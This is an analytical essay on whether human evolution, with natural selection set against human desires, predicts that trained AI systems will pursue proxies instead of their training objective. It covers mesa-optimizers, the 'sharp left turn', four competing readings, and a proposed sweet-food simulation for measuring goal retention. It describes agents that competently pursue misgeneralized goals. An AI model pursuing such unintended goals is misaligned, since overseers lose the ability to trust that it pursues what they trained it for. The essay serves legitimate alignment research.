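# Four readings of human evolution as evidence about AI goals, and what each predicts in simulation

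## The argument from human evolution to AI goals

Writers on AI safety use human evolution as an analogy to predict what goals an AI system will end up with. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans pursue food, sex, status and love, and many use contraception. Developers build AI systems with a process that also favours some results over others, so the human case might be evidence about whether the finished system will pursue what the process favoured. People have drawn four different lessons from the analogy, and they disagree about whether the human case was a failure.

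### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring than others. In the simplest definition, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves to the next generation. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives an example with moths. If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed, and survivors have 300 offspring on average, fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. In a sooty city, a gene variant for darker wings might raise survival to 1.33%, and so raise fitness to about 4. If both kinds start in equal numbers, the fitter kind makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

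An animal can pass on its genes by having offspring or by helping its relatives, which carry many of the same genes. An animal that never breeds but keeps its sister's young alive still helps pass copies of its genes to the next generation. The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964 to cover both routes. Writers on AI usually call it "inclusive genetic fitness", or just "fitness".

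AI developers mostly work with neural networks, programs that compute an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developers choose a loss function, a formula for how badly the network did on an example. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts that weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Training repeats this step a great many times.

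In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens to the agent. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action given what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, without anyone supplying the right action. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the agent may not contain a copy of it or have any goal at all.

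### An optimizer inside an optimizer

Training can also produce a system that is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights.

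If the trained network also searches, for example by comparing plans before it acts, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" here means below, as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers specify the base objective, which is the standard by which training selects networks. The mesa-objective is the standard by which the network selects its own outputs, and nobody specifies it directly. It is whatever objective training happened to find that performed well.

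An agent's goal can differ from the intended one without the difference showing during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. There, it would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail to reach either. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger used a different maze to make the same point, that behaviour in the training mazes cannot distinguish an agent with the intended goal from one whose goal merely coincides with it there.

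In the paper's other illustration, human evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is roughly the base objective, and brains are the mesa-optimizers. On this account, plants only carry out heuristics that selection gave them, while humans work out how to get what they want. Humans therefore do things without evolutionary precedent, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues caution in a footnote that the comparison will not "live up to intense scrutiny"; they offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

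Brains learn as well as plan. Selection acts on genes across generations, which is the outer loop. Within a single lifetime, a brain changes with experience, partly under the influence of innate rewards such as the pleasure of sweet food, and this is the inner loop. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require a mesa-optimizer to learn, so a network that plans with fixed weights would count. A person can therefore think that AI training will produce mesa-optimizers and still doubt that it has anything like the two loops that produced humans.

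### The inference in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured humans for their inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way.
4. So a trained AI may not aim at what its training rewarded.

Sotala, who rejects the argument, reports the usual version without premise 3. The argument still needs that premise, because premises 1 and 2 are only about humans.

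Premise 2 is consistent with people wanting children and loving them. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) defends only the claim that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. He tests it with an imaginary offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves the same fitness function by calculation, and does it better. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept the offer, but Soares would refuse it.

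The "may" in step 4 also covers claims of very different strengths. An existence proof shows only that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that pursue another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a much stronger claim. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that training on even a very exact and simple loss function does not produce a mind that pursues it, that this happened in "the only case we know about", and that there are deep reasons to expect it to happen again.

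How strong premise 3 must be depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. The weak conclusion needs only a loose similarity between evolution and gradient descent, since both keep what scores well without selecting directly on motives. The strong conclusion requires that whatever caused the mismatch in humans also operates in gradient descent, so supporting it requires an explanation of that cause.

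### The four readings

On the first reading, learned agents pursue proxies, which are things that correlated with the outer objective during the process that shaped them, as sweetness correlated with nutrition. When circumstances change so that a proxy no longer leads to the objective, the agents still follow the proxy. People who hold this view accept all three premises and make the conclusion more specific by naming what the AI will aim at instead. The title of an older essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, summarizes the biological half of the view. Yudkowsky and Soares restate the full view in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the example of squirrels that hoard nuts because they want to hoard nuts.

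The second reading is that goals generalize worse than capabilities. An agent whose abilities grow suddenly will stay effective in situations far from its training, but the goal that training seemed to have given it will not carry over. Yudkowsky also holds this reading, and Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, called the predicted moment the "sharp left turn". Both accept the three premises, but they add to premise 2 that human behaviour diverged from fitness late, after human abilities had grown rapidly.

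The third reading is an objection to premise 3. Natural selection built learners that each started afresh and learned for a lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the network whose behaviour is in question. On this reading, the gap between fitness and human desires is therefore no evidence of how far an AI's goals will stray from its training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, fully accepts premise 2, describing "near-total misalignment" between human values and fitness, but disputes what follows for AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take the same side in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, and their essay is a reply to critics of their work.

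The fourth reading is that humans remain largely aligned with reproduction. If their history is evidence about AI, it suggests that trained goals hold up fairly well. Supporters of this reading reject premise 2, but for different reasons. Sotala argues that selection acted on particular traits, such as caring for one's children, and that people still have those traits. This amounts to rejecting premise 1 as well. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points to how many humans there are. Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, takes selection in its broadest sense to favour whatever continues to exist, and thinks humanity may do that spectacularly well.

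The first two readings are compatible, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold both. The third and fourth are both comforting but hard to combine, because anyone who rejects premise 3 can't use any of the human record as evidence, including the parts that look good.

Someone can reject the analogy and still be pessimistic. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, calls evolution "not a great analogy" for AI training but is mostly pessimistic for other reasons. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to breeding instead, because breeders, like AI developers, choose what to select for and in what surroundings. The essay calls the resulting dogs "somewhat reassuring".

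### One case with a known outcome

Human history cannot show which of these views is right, because natural selection has produced only one species that builds rockets and contraceptives. Nobody can rerun the process to see whether another such species would also limit its births, or whether humans would have done so under slightly different conditions.

Everyone in the debate also knew the outcome before writing a word. No reading gets credit for having foreseen contraception, and each has a description of it ready:

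- For somebody who holds the first reading, it shows a desire for sex that once led to children and now need not.
- Yudkowsky stresses the timing, with alignment breaking in one fast burst of technology tens of thousands of years after modern humans appeared.
- Pope denies that a trained creature changed its behaviour at all. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same design, and they learned different things because they grew up in different worlds.
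- Sotala denies that anything broke. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and foragers had smaller families than farmers, so the evolved weighing of children against other goods is still at work.

All four descriptions fit the fact that people in rich countries have few children.

People also disagree about how to measure evolutionary success. Cannell counts copies of human genes and finds that humans outscore a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude. A commenter under the essay replies that selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency within a population, and that people plainly fail to maximize that, often knowingly. Under Grace's essay, another commenter doubts that there is a right measure. If people replaced their DNA with some other technology, they could be counted as succeeding or failing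 by evolution's standard. The commenter sees no correct way to choose, because selection in the past rewarded only genes made of DNA, which is consistent with either answer.

Writers also disagree about whether human evolution should count as evidence about AI goals at all. Pope argues that once people understand the mechanism behind an event, and know that AI development lacks it, they should stop citing the event in forecasts about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule would exclude almost every argument from past cases.

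### What a reading must do to predict something

Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it covers only future superintelligent AI and yields no testable predictions about earlier systems. Soares had partly conceded this in 2022, when he wrote that people have already seen most of the evidence that could have served as a warning. The objection also applies to the other readings, because most of their support comes from human evolution, whose outcome is already known.

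The remedy is an ordinary one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it, people should evaluate hypotheses by what they imply about the likelihood of the evidence. For two rival readings A and B and an observation E, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of A over B after seeing E = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B).

How far a result favours reading A over reading B depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they give it. Suppose simulated agents evolve where sweetness marks nutritious food, and an experimenter then moves them to a world where it marks poison. If, to use invented numbers, the probability that they keep eating sweet things is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, then seeing them do so multiplies the odds in favour of A by four. If the probability is 0.8 under both, the result does not help us choose between them, even if it illustrates A vividly.

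By this standard, step 4 of the inference is not a prediction, because "may not aim" is compatible with every possible result. To make it one, someone has to specify how often this happens, under which conditions, and compared with what.

The third reading also needs to be restated as a prediction, because as it stands it only undercuts a forecast. One fair way to restate it is that the mismatch should be large when an outer process builds a learner that then learns by itself, and much smaller when gradient descent shapes the agent directly. Someone who holds the first reading and takes premise 3 seriously expects a mismatch in both cases, so only the results of direct training can distinguish the two readings.

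The fourth reading gives a prediction only if its supporters choose their measure of success in advance, because a population can grow while its members pass up most of their chances to reproduce. In a simulation, the experimenter at least can't choose the outer objective afterwards, because they have to write it into the program before the first agent runs.

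## A simulation on which all four readings can be tested

This report compares the four readings using one experiment to which they all apply, a simulated world of sweet and bland food constructed for this purpose. The mathematics comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), who asked in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* why evolution would make play and exploration rewarding in themselves.

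### The optimal reward function

In Singh and colleagues' framework, the outer loop chooses a reward function and nothing else. An agent spends a lifetime learning from that reward, and the outer loop then scores the lifetime for fitness. The optimal reward function r∗ is the one with the highest average score:

r∗ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

- A is the agent, meaning its learning algorithm with all its settings. A(r) is that agent learning from the reward function r.
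- R is the set of reward functions that this agent could have.
- E is an environment, and P is the probability distribution from which the program draws it.
- h is the history of one lifetime, which covers everything the agent observed and did. ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the agent living in E. Chance plays a part, so the same pairing can produce many different histories.
- F is the fitness function, which turns a history into a single number, such as a count of offspring.
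- 𝔼 averages that number over environments and histories, and arg max picks the r for which the average is highest.

In practice a program estimates the average. It draws an environment, gives a new learner small random starting values, runs one lifetime, records the fitness, and repeats. In one experiment Singh and colleagues did this for 54,000 candidate reward functions.

R must include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent directly for fitness, for instance with one point per birth. r∗ can never lead to less expected fitness than this reward, because the search could always have returned it. r∗ can lead to more, as it did in Singh and colleagues' own experiments. To explain why, they cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by simply wanting descendants. Real agents lack that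 understanding, so they have more descendants if evolution makes them value intermediate steps such as eating and sex.

So a proxy can be the correct solution to the outer loop's problem, but only on average over P. If the agent later meets an environment unlike those in P (a change machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift), r∗ may do far worse than a reward for births would have, and the formula doesn't limit how much worse.

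### The sweet-food world

Agents live on a grid scattered with food, half of it sweet and half bland. Each item holds either one unit of nutrition or none. Agents can detect sweetness from a distance, and nutritious items also have a faint smell that an agent could learn to follow. An agent that has eaten 20 units of nutrition produces one offspring, without a partner. Agents die after a fixed lifespan. F(h) is an agent's number of offspring.

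In the old world, 95% of the sweet items and 5% of the bland ones are nutritious. In the new world the figures are 10% and 90%. Suppose the outer loop has run in the old world and produced agents that go for sweet food, and that the agents in the new world are also much better foragers. With invented numbers, averaged over many lifetimes, the result might be:

| | Old world | New world |
|---|---|---|
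| Sweet items gathered | 100 | 300 |
| Nutritious items among them | 95 | 30 |
| Offspring | 95 / 20 = 4.75 | 30 / 20 = 1.5 |
| Offspring of an equally skilled agent that seeks nutrition | 100 / 20 = 5 | 300 / 20 = 15 |
| Goal retention | 4.75 / 5 = 0.95 | 1.5 / 15 = 0.10 |

Goal retention is how much of the outer objective an agent achieves, divided by how much an equally competent agent would achieve by pursuing that objective directly. Competence is how well an agent attains whatever it pursues, measured here by the number of items it gathers in a lifetime. Competence has tripled while goal retention has fallen from 0.95 to 0.10.

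The offspring count alone would not show this. An agent that navigates the new world badly and gathers only 30 items, all nutritious, also has 1.5 offspring. Its goal retention is 1, because a nutrition-seeker that navigated equally badly would do no better. The count can even rise while goal retention falls. If 120 of the 300 sweet items were nutritious, the agent would have 6 offspring, more than in the old world, with a goal retention of 0.40.

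*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction, between agents that fail to do anything sensible in a new environment and agents that competently pursue the wrong thing. One of its tests closely resembles the sweet-food world. The researchers rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

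*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to keep the two measurements separate. If an agent plans with an internal model of the world and an internal estimate of reward, improving the world model makes it less likely to make mistakes. But if the estimate of reward is biased, the same improvement also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

Goal retention can't show whether an outcome is harmful or just disappointing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection to any score that compares an agent with the best achievable result, and proposes also comparing the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. For foragers the natural threshold is one offspring each. When offspring per forager fall from 1.5 to 0.75, goal retention falls only from 0.10 to 0.05, but the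 population goes from growing by half every generation to dying out. An experimenter should therefore report both goal retention and offspring per forager.

### What an experimenter can switch

The table leaves open how the agents came to like sweet food and what happened to them when the world changed. An experimenter can vary seven things:

- stop the outer loop when the world changes, or let it continue, so that lineages with less of a sweet tooth can spread;
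- move a frozen agent, which no longer learns, into the new world, or raise a new learner there afresh with the same inherited design;
- have the outer loop set the reward function, or have it set the behaviour itself;
- run the outer loop by mutation and selection, or by gradient updates;
- make fitness available as a signal that the reward function can use, or hide it;
- impose the change in the food, or let the agents bring it about;
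- let offspring inherit what their parents learned, or let that knowledge die with the parents.

Seven two-way switches give 128 combinations, some of which make little sense. Natural selection and ordinary AI training differ on several switches, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters.

Outer loops differ in what they set and how they search. Natural selection sets innate rewards by mutation, and ordinary training sets behaviour by gradients. Researchers have also built the other two combinations, setting rewards by gradients and behaviour by mutation. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to find a reward function. Each agent started life with random behaviour, and only the reward function carried over from one lifetime to the next. The program calculated how a small change to the reward function would have altered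 what the agent learned, and therefore its score over the whole lifetime. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adjusted all the weights of language models with billions of parameters by scoring randomly altered copies, without gradients or a separate inner learner.

| | The outer loop sets the reward function | The outer loop sets the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | natural selection, roughly | Qiu and colleagues |
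| Gradients | Zheng and colleagues | ordinary AI training |

Researchers sometimes choose a search method for convenience. *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a two-loop system that uses an evolutionary method in the outer loop, where gradients would also have worked. Its designers preferred the evolutionary method because it works with any kind of inner learner and avoids gradients that can be unstable and take a lot of compute.

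"Mutation" also needs a more careful definition than it usually gets. Evolution strategies, the method Qiu and colleagues used, do not keep the best mutant and discard the rest. Each step makes N copies of the current weights θ, adds random noise εᵢ to each copy, and scores it. The new weights are

θ + (α/N) × the sum of Zᵢεᵢ over all copies,

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which copy i beat the average copy. A copy that did worse than average therefore pushes the weights away from its own noise. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, tuned language models this way with 30 copies per step. For nearly all of training the copies did worse than the model they came from, and the model still improved steadily. A breeder who only ever replaced a parent with a better offspring would have been stuck. Anyone who wants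 a stand-in for natural selection should therefore keep the fitter individuals and let them reproduce, and treat evolution strategies as a separate case.

The two-loop design is now used beyond toy worlds. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes an outer loop that proposes reward functions for agents doing text-based household tasks and for models solving mathematics problems. In *R²E* (2026), a language model generates candidate reward functions for agents in physics simulations. The measure of task success serves only to choose between these reward functions, and the inner learner never observes it.

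In the hidden setting of the fitness switch, agents in the sweet-food world would sense neither nutrition nor births. The set R would then contain no fitness-based reward, so Singh and colleagues' guarantee would no longer hold. The agents would have to pursue some proxy, so finding that they do would not be a discovery. In an intermediate setting, agents sense births but get no other information about nutrition. A reward for births is then correct but arrives only once in 20 units, while a reward for sweetness is slightly wrong but arrives all the time.

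If the outer loop continues after the shift, the experimenter has to decide when to measure. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), if a whole population evolves, each individual's surroundings change as its neighbours do, and the reward functions never settle on a fixed point. The experimenter therefore can't wait for the sweet tooth to reach its final strength, and should fix the number of generations beforehand. Running a full lifetime of learning inside every step of evolution also takes a lot of compute, which limits the number of generations.

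Unlike frozen agents, agents raised afresh can discover early in life that bland food leads to births, provided their reward function registers births. Pope has this setting in mind when he treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. For a one-loop agent, this means training a new network in the new world. An experimenter can also let the old agent keep learning after the shift, which is an intermediate case between freezing it and raising a new one.

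The agents can cause the shift themselves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which agents earn reward by felling trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left. The agents learned continuously, and as they got better at felling, they felled every tree in most of their worlds. They learned to leave some trees standing only after a long period of almost no reward. In another world from the paper, agents collect apples, and pick up shields because a shield destroys any monster that runs into it. One agent was trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around. In longer episodes, it outlived the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

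To allow the same thing with sweet food, the experimenter could let the agents refine one nutritious item into several sweet ones with no nutritional value. Better foragers would then make their own environment less nutritious. This is closer to what humans did, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because competence and the size of the shift rise together. If the experimenter imposes the shift instead, they can raise one without the other.

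Offspring that learn from their parents where the nutritious food grows may avoid sweet food that has no nutritional value, but they might also pick up the habit of following their elders to the sweet patches. Shah and colleagues examined an agent trained alongside an expert bot that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot even though it could observe that it was losing points.

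### Inferring the goal from choices

If the outer loop sets the reward function, the experimenter can print it and see that it gives one point per sweet item, but this doesn't show what the agent learned to pursue. A one-loop agent's goal can't be read off in the same way, because none of the trained network's weights is labelled "sweetness" or "nutrition". Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended objective, which training rewarded, from the behavioural objective, which the agent's behaviour appears to optimize.

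To find the behavioural objective, an experimenter has to make the agent choose between the proxy and the objective. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its choices depended more on colour than on shape. The equivalent test in the sweet-food world places a sweet item with no nutritional value and a bland, nutritious one at equal distances from the agent.

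One pair of objects is not much to infer a goal from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested each of their maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 coloured shapes, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither. They then checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Their model gives every object a score s, and the probability of choosing A over B is

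1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If an agent chose sweet, empty food over bland, nutritious food nine times in ten, the two foods' scores would differ by about 2.2. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the data, and the fitted scores correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in almost 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be that consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

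An agent's choices can only distinguish between goals that would lead to different choices. Langosco and colleagues' best-known agent learned to play a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. To test whether it was seeking the wall or just moving right, they made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction.

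They also propose a test of whether an agent has a goal at all. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for moving. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

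What an agent learns depends partly on how often training offers such choices. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can lose the agent some of its true reward. The share of such levels is α in training and β, which is larger, afterwards. The paper proves that an agent pursuing only the proxy can pass as fully trained if α is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum. In the old sweet-food world, such an agent loses only 5% of its possible offspring, so training that stops within 5% of the optimum can't exclude it. In two of the paper's three test worlds, ordinary training produced proxy-seekers until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Reports of such experiments need to include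 α because it is one of the main causes of the result.

### Measuring competence separately

The denominator of goal retention is the number of offspring an equally competent agent would have if it sought nutrition, so the experimenter has to build that agent or estimate its offspring. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a trained network as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. The experimenter can copy the sweet-seeking agent, train the copy briefly on a reward for nutrition, and count its offspring. If the copy soon gathers 300 nutritious items in a lifetime, the original was, by this test, capable of having 15 offspring.

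Other checks require no further training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that their agents still earned high reward in levels where the proxy and the true goal agree, and counted how much of the proxy the agents obtained in levels where the two conflict. In this simulation, a field where all the food is both sweet and nutritious would allow the first check, and the 300 sweet items in the new world allow the second.

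Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, break a task into parts. They gave language models simulated blocks to stack, measured separately how well each model could estimate heights or compare arrangements, and calculated what it would score if it used those abilities fully. Their measure is

(actual score − baseline score) / (score with full use of abilities − baseline score),

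where the baseline acts at random. Subtracting a baseline matters because an agent can reach some of a goal by accident. Langosco and colleagues made a similar correction when they calculated how often a player would hit the coin if the coin were invisible.

A suitable baseline for foragers is an equally skilled agent that eats whatever is nearest. Half of all the food is nutritious in both worlds, so this agent has 2.5 offspring in the old world and 7.5 in the new. The sweet-seeker's adjusted score is (4.75 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.9 in the old world and (1.5 − 7.5) / (15 − 7.5) = −0.8 in the new one. The negative score means that the sweet-seeker would have more offspring in the new world if it had no food preference. This isn't apparent from its goal retention of 0.10, which looks like a small remnant of the original goal.

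The comparison agent must also have the same senses as the agent under test. Without a sense of smell, the best strategy in the old world is to eat only sweet food, which yields 4.75 offspring, so the sweet-seeker's goal retention is exactly 1. In the new world, the best strategy is to eat only bland food, which yields 270 units of nutrition and 13.5 offspring, and the sweet-seeker's goal retention falls to 1.5 / 13.5, or about 0.11. For agents that can't smell, the old world contains no evidence of a wrong goal.

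## First reading: inner optimizers pursue proxies

The first reading starts from how an outer loop chooses between agents. It scores what they do, so their goals affect the score only through their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues write this as one maximization inside another:

θ∗ = arg max over θ of 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the agent's weights, or for its genes in the biological case. The agent follows the policy π_θ that does best by its own objective, O_mesa. The outer loop picks the θ whose policy does best by the outer objective, O_base. Two goals that lead to the same policy in training get the same score. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would score the same.

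This shows only that proxies are possible. The reading needs three more premises: that an outer loop produces proxies more easily than the objective itself, that agents keep pursuing a proxy after it stops leading to the objective, and that gradient descent is like natural selection in both respects. Soares's refusal to trade his enjoyment of scenery for a fitness calculator supports the second premise for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares address the third in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that gradient descent strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour right away, even if that is a drive nobody intended. Most of the theoretical work concerns the first premise, that proxies are easier to produce than the objective.

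### Why an outer loop would install proxies

Fitness is hard to learn from because its signals come late and rarely. In the old sweet-food world, an agent that eats 100 items without regard to taste has 2.5 offspring on average, so it gets only two or three signals in its life about which food matters. If it starts with bland food and sticks to it, it eats five units of nutrition and has no offspring. A reward for sweetness gives it a signal at every sweet bite.

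In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky says that innate rewards correlate closely with what an animal does and only distantly with its fitness. Eating sugary food in autumn leads an animal to store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. An animal that likes apples only has to work out how to get more of them.

Animals can't sense fitness either. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that selection could not have given men a mechanism of sexual attraction that detects a woman's age directly, only mechanisms that detect visible features that went with age over many generations. Genes are even harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA exists, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness. A desire for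 food can be much simpler to specify, because it refers to things humans can sense.

Even an animal with the right model would have to do a lot of reasoning with it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that this slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who wants to avoid pain can skip that reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation, because the outer loop has already found which proxies are useful and the agent can spend its effort on pursuing them.

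Instincts also evolved before the ability to plan. Squirrels' ancestors had to get through winter before any of them could understand it, so the ones that felt like hiding nuts survived. The instinct didn't have to work very well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which squirrels left more than 70% of their hidden nuts unrecovered. *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that when brains capable of planning appeared, having them plan for the existing rewards was a fairly small change, while rebuilding them around fitness would have been a very large one.

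Two economic models make part of this precise. In Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), *Information, evolution and utility*, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. Its chance of success, which means surviving to reproduce, is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent has only noisy signals of p and q, and has to use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth y in itself. Let Δ = p − q be the true benefit of accepting and δ the agent's estimate of it. Then

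- the best rule is to accept when Δ > 0;
- the agent accepts when y + δ > 0.

This yields the result that Singh and colleagues cite. Apart from coincidences, y = 0 is best only if the agent processes its signals flawlessly. Otherwise the best y satisfies 𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0, so it depends on the decisions where the agent is nearly indifferent between its options.

As an invented example, suppose the agent always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1, so that δ = Δ − 0.1. A taste for food of y = 0.1 cancels this error exactly, and the agent always decides correctly. If the agent then moves to a world where it overestimates the benefit by 0.1, the same taste adds to the error instead of cancelling it. The agent now eats whenever Δ > −0.2, even if eating lowers its chance of success by almost 20 percentage points.

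Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide the information differently. Evolutionary history contains stable facts, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy, while the individual learns local facts, such as where the prey is. They show that under certain conditions the individual makes the best choice, given all of this information, if its utility is

U = offspring + α(x, s),

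where x is the action, s is the stable information, and α is an extra liking for particular actions. The more precise the stable information is compared with what the individual can find out, the larger this extra liking should be.

In both models, though, the agent still values offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels note that giving success zero or negative utility is strictly worse than giving it positive utility. So the models explain why selection would add proxies to the objective, but not why it would leave the objective out, unless the agents could not represent it.

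### The weak version and the strong version

That gap separates two claims that people often make together. The weak version is that an outer loop gives agents some goals that are only proxies for its objective. The strong version is that agents do not acquire the objective itself as a goal, even when they can represent it.

The weak version is old and, for animals, hardly controversial. In a 1988 passage that appears in *Response to Buller*, the evolutionary psychologists Daly and Wilson wrote that "no one imagines" fitness to be a goal in any direct sense. Yudkowsky needs the strong version for his claim that training on a loss function does not produce a mind that pursues that function.

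Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can take in the base objective. It can internalize the objective, meaning the outer loop adjusts the agent's own goal until it matches the base objective. Or it can merely model the objective as a fact about the world, which it may use or ignore. A student who reads about inclusive fitness in a textbook has modelled it, but according to the strong version, this doesn't make the student want it. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives "Where's the fun in that?" as the typical reaction to learning about evolution.

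However, humans are a poor test of the strong version. As the same essay points out, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, so selection had almost no time to favour people who understood fitness and wanted it over people who understood it and didn't care. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce fitness maximizers. The human case supports the claim that learning about the objective late does not create a desire for it, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that can represent the objective throughout training, as a network trained on human writing might.

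Human evolution offers some indirect evidence on that. Our ancestors could presumably count their surviving grandchildren, which is a much better measure of fitness than the taste of food, yet selection did not make the number of grandchildren most people's main goal. But perhaps planning for grandchildren was too difficult to be worth the effort, in which case having the concept alone would not have helped.

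A few people may be exceptions. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares, describes people who approach every major decision by asking how to have the most and the best offspring. The reply's title now begins with "Deprecated". In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a handful of people may care deeply about their genes, but suspect that others who seem to care are really trying to beat the competition. If there are real exceptions, the strong version does not always hold, but it could still usually hold.

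### Sperm banks and replaced DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares use two examples that separate passing on genes from the things people like about reproducing. The first, sperm donation, is real. A donor can have many genetic children without raising any of them, yet men compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate, and sperm banks have to pay donors.

The weak version explains this easily, since a desire for sex or status gives nobody a reason to visit a sperm bank. The example also bears on the strong version, because potential donors know that a donation can produce children. If the payment covers a man's time and trouble, even a slight desire for more genetic descendants should be enough to make him donate. Most men don't, so either they have almost no such desire or something outweighs it, such as unease about having children they will never meet. That unease would itself be a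 proxy, since it concerns raising children rather than passing on genes.

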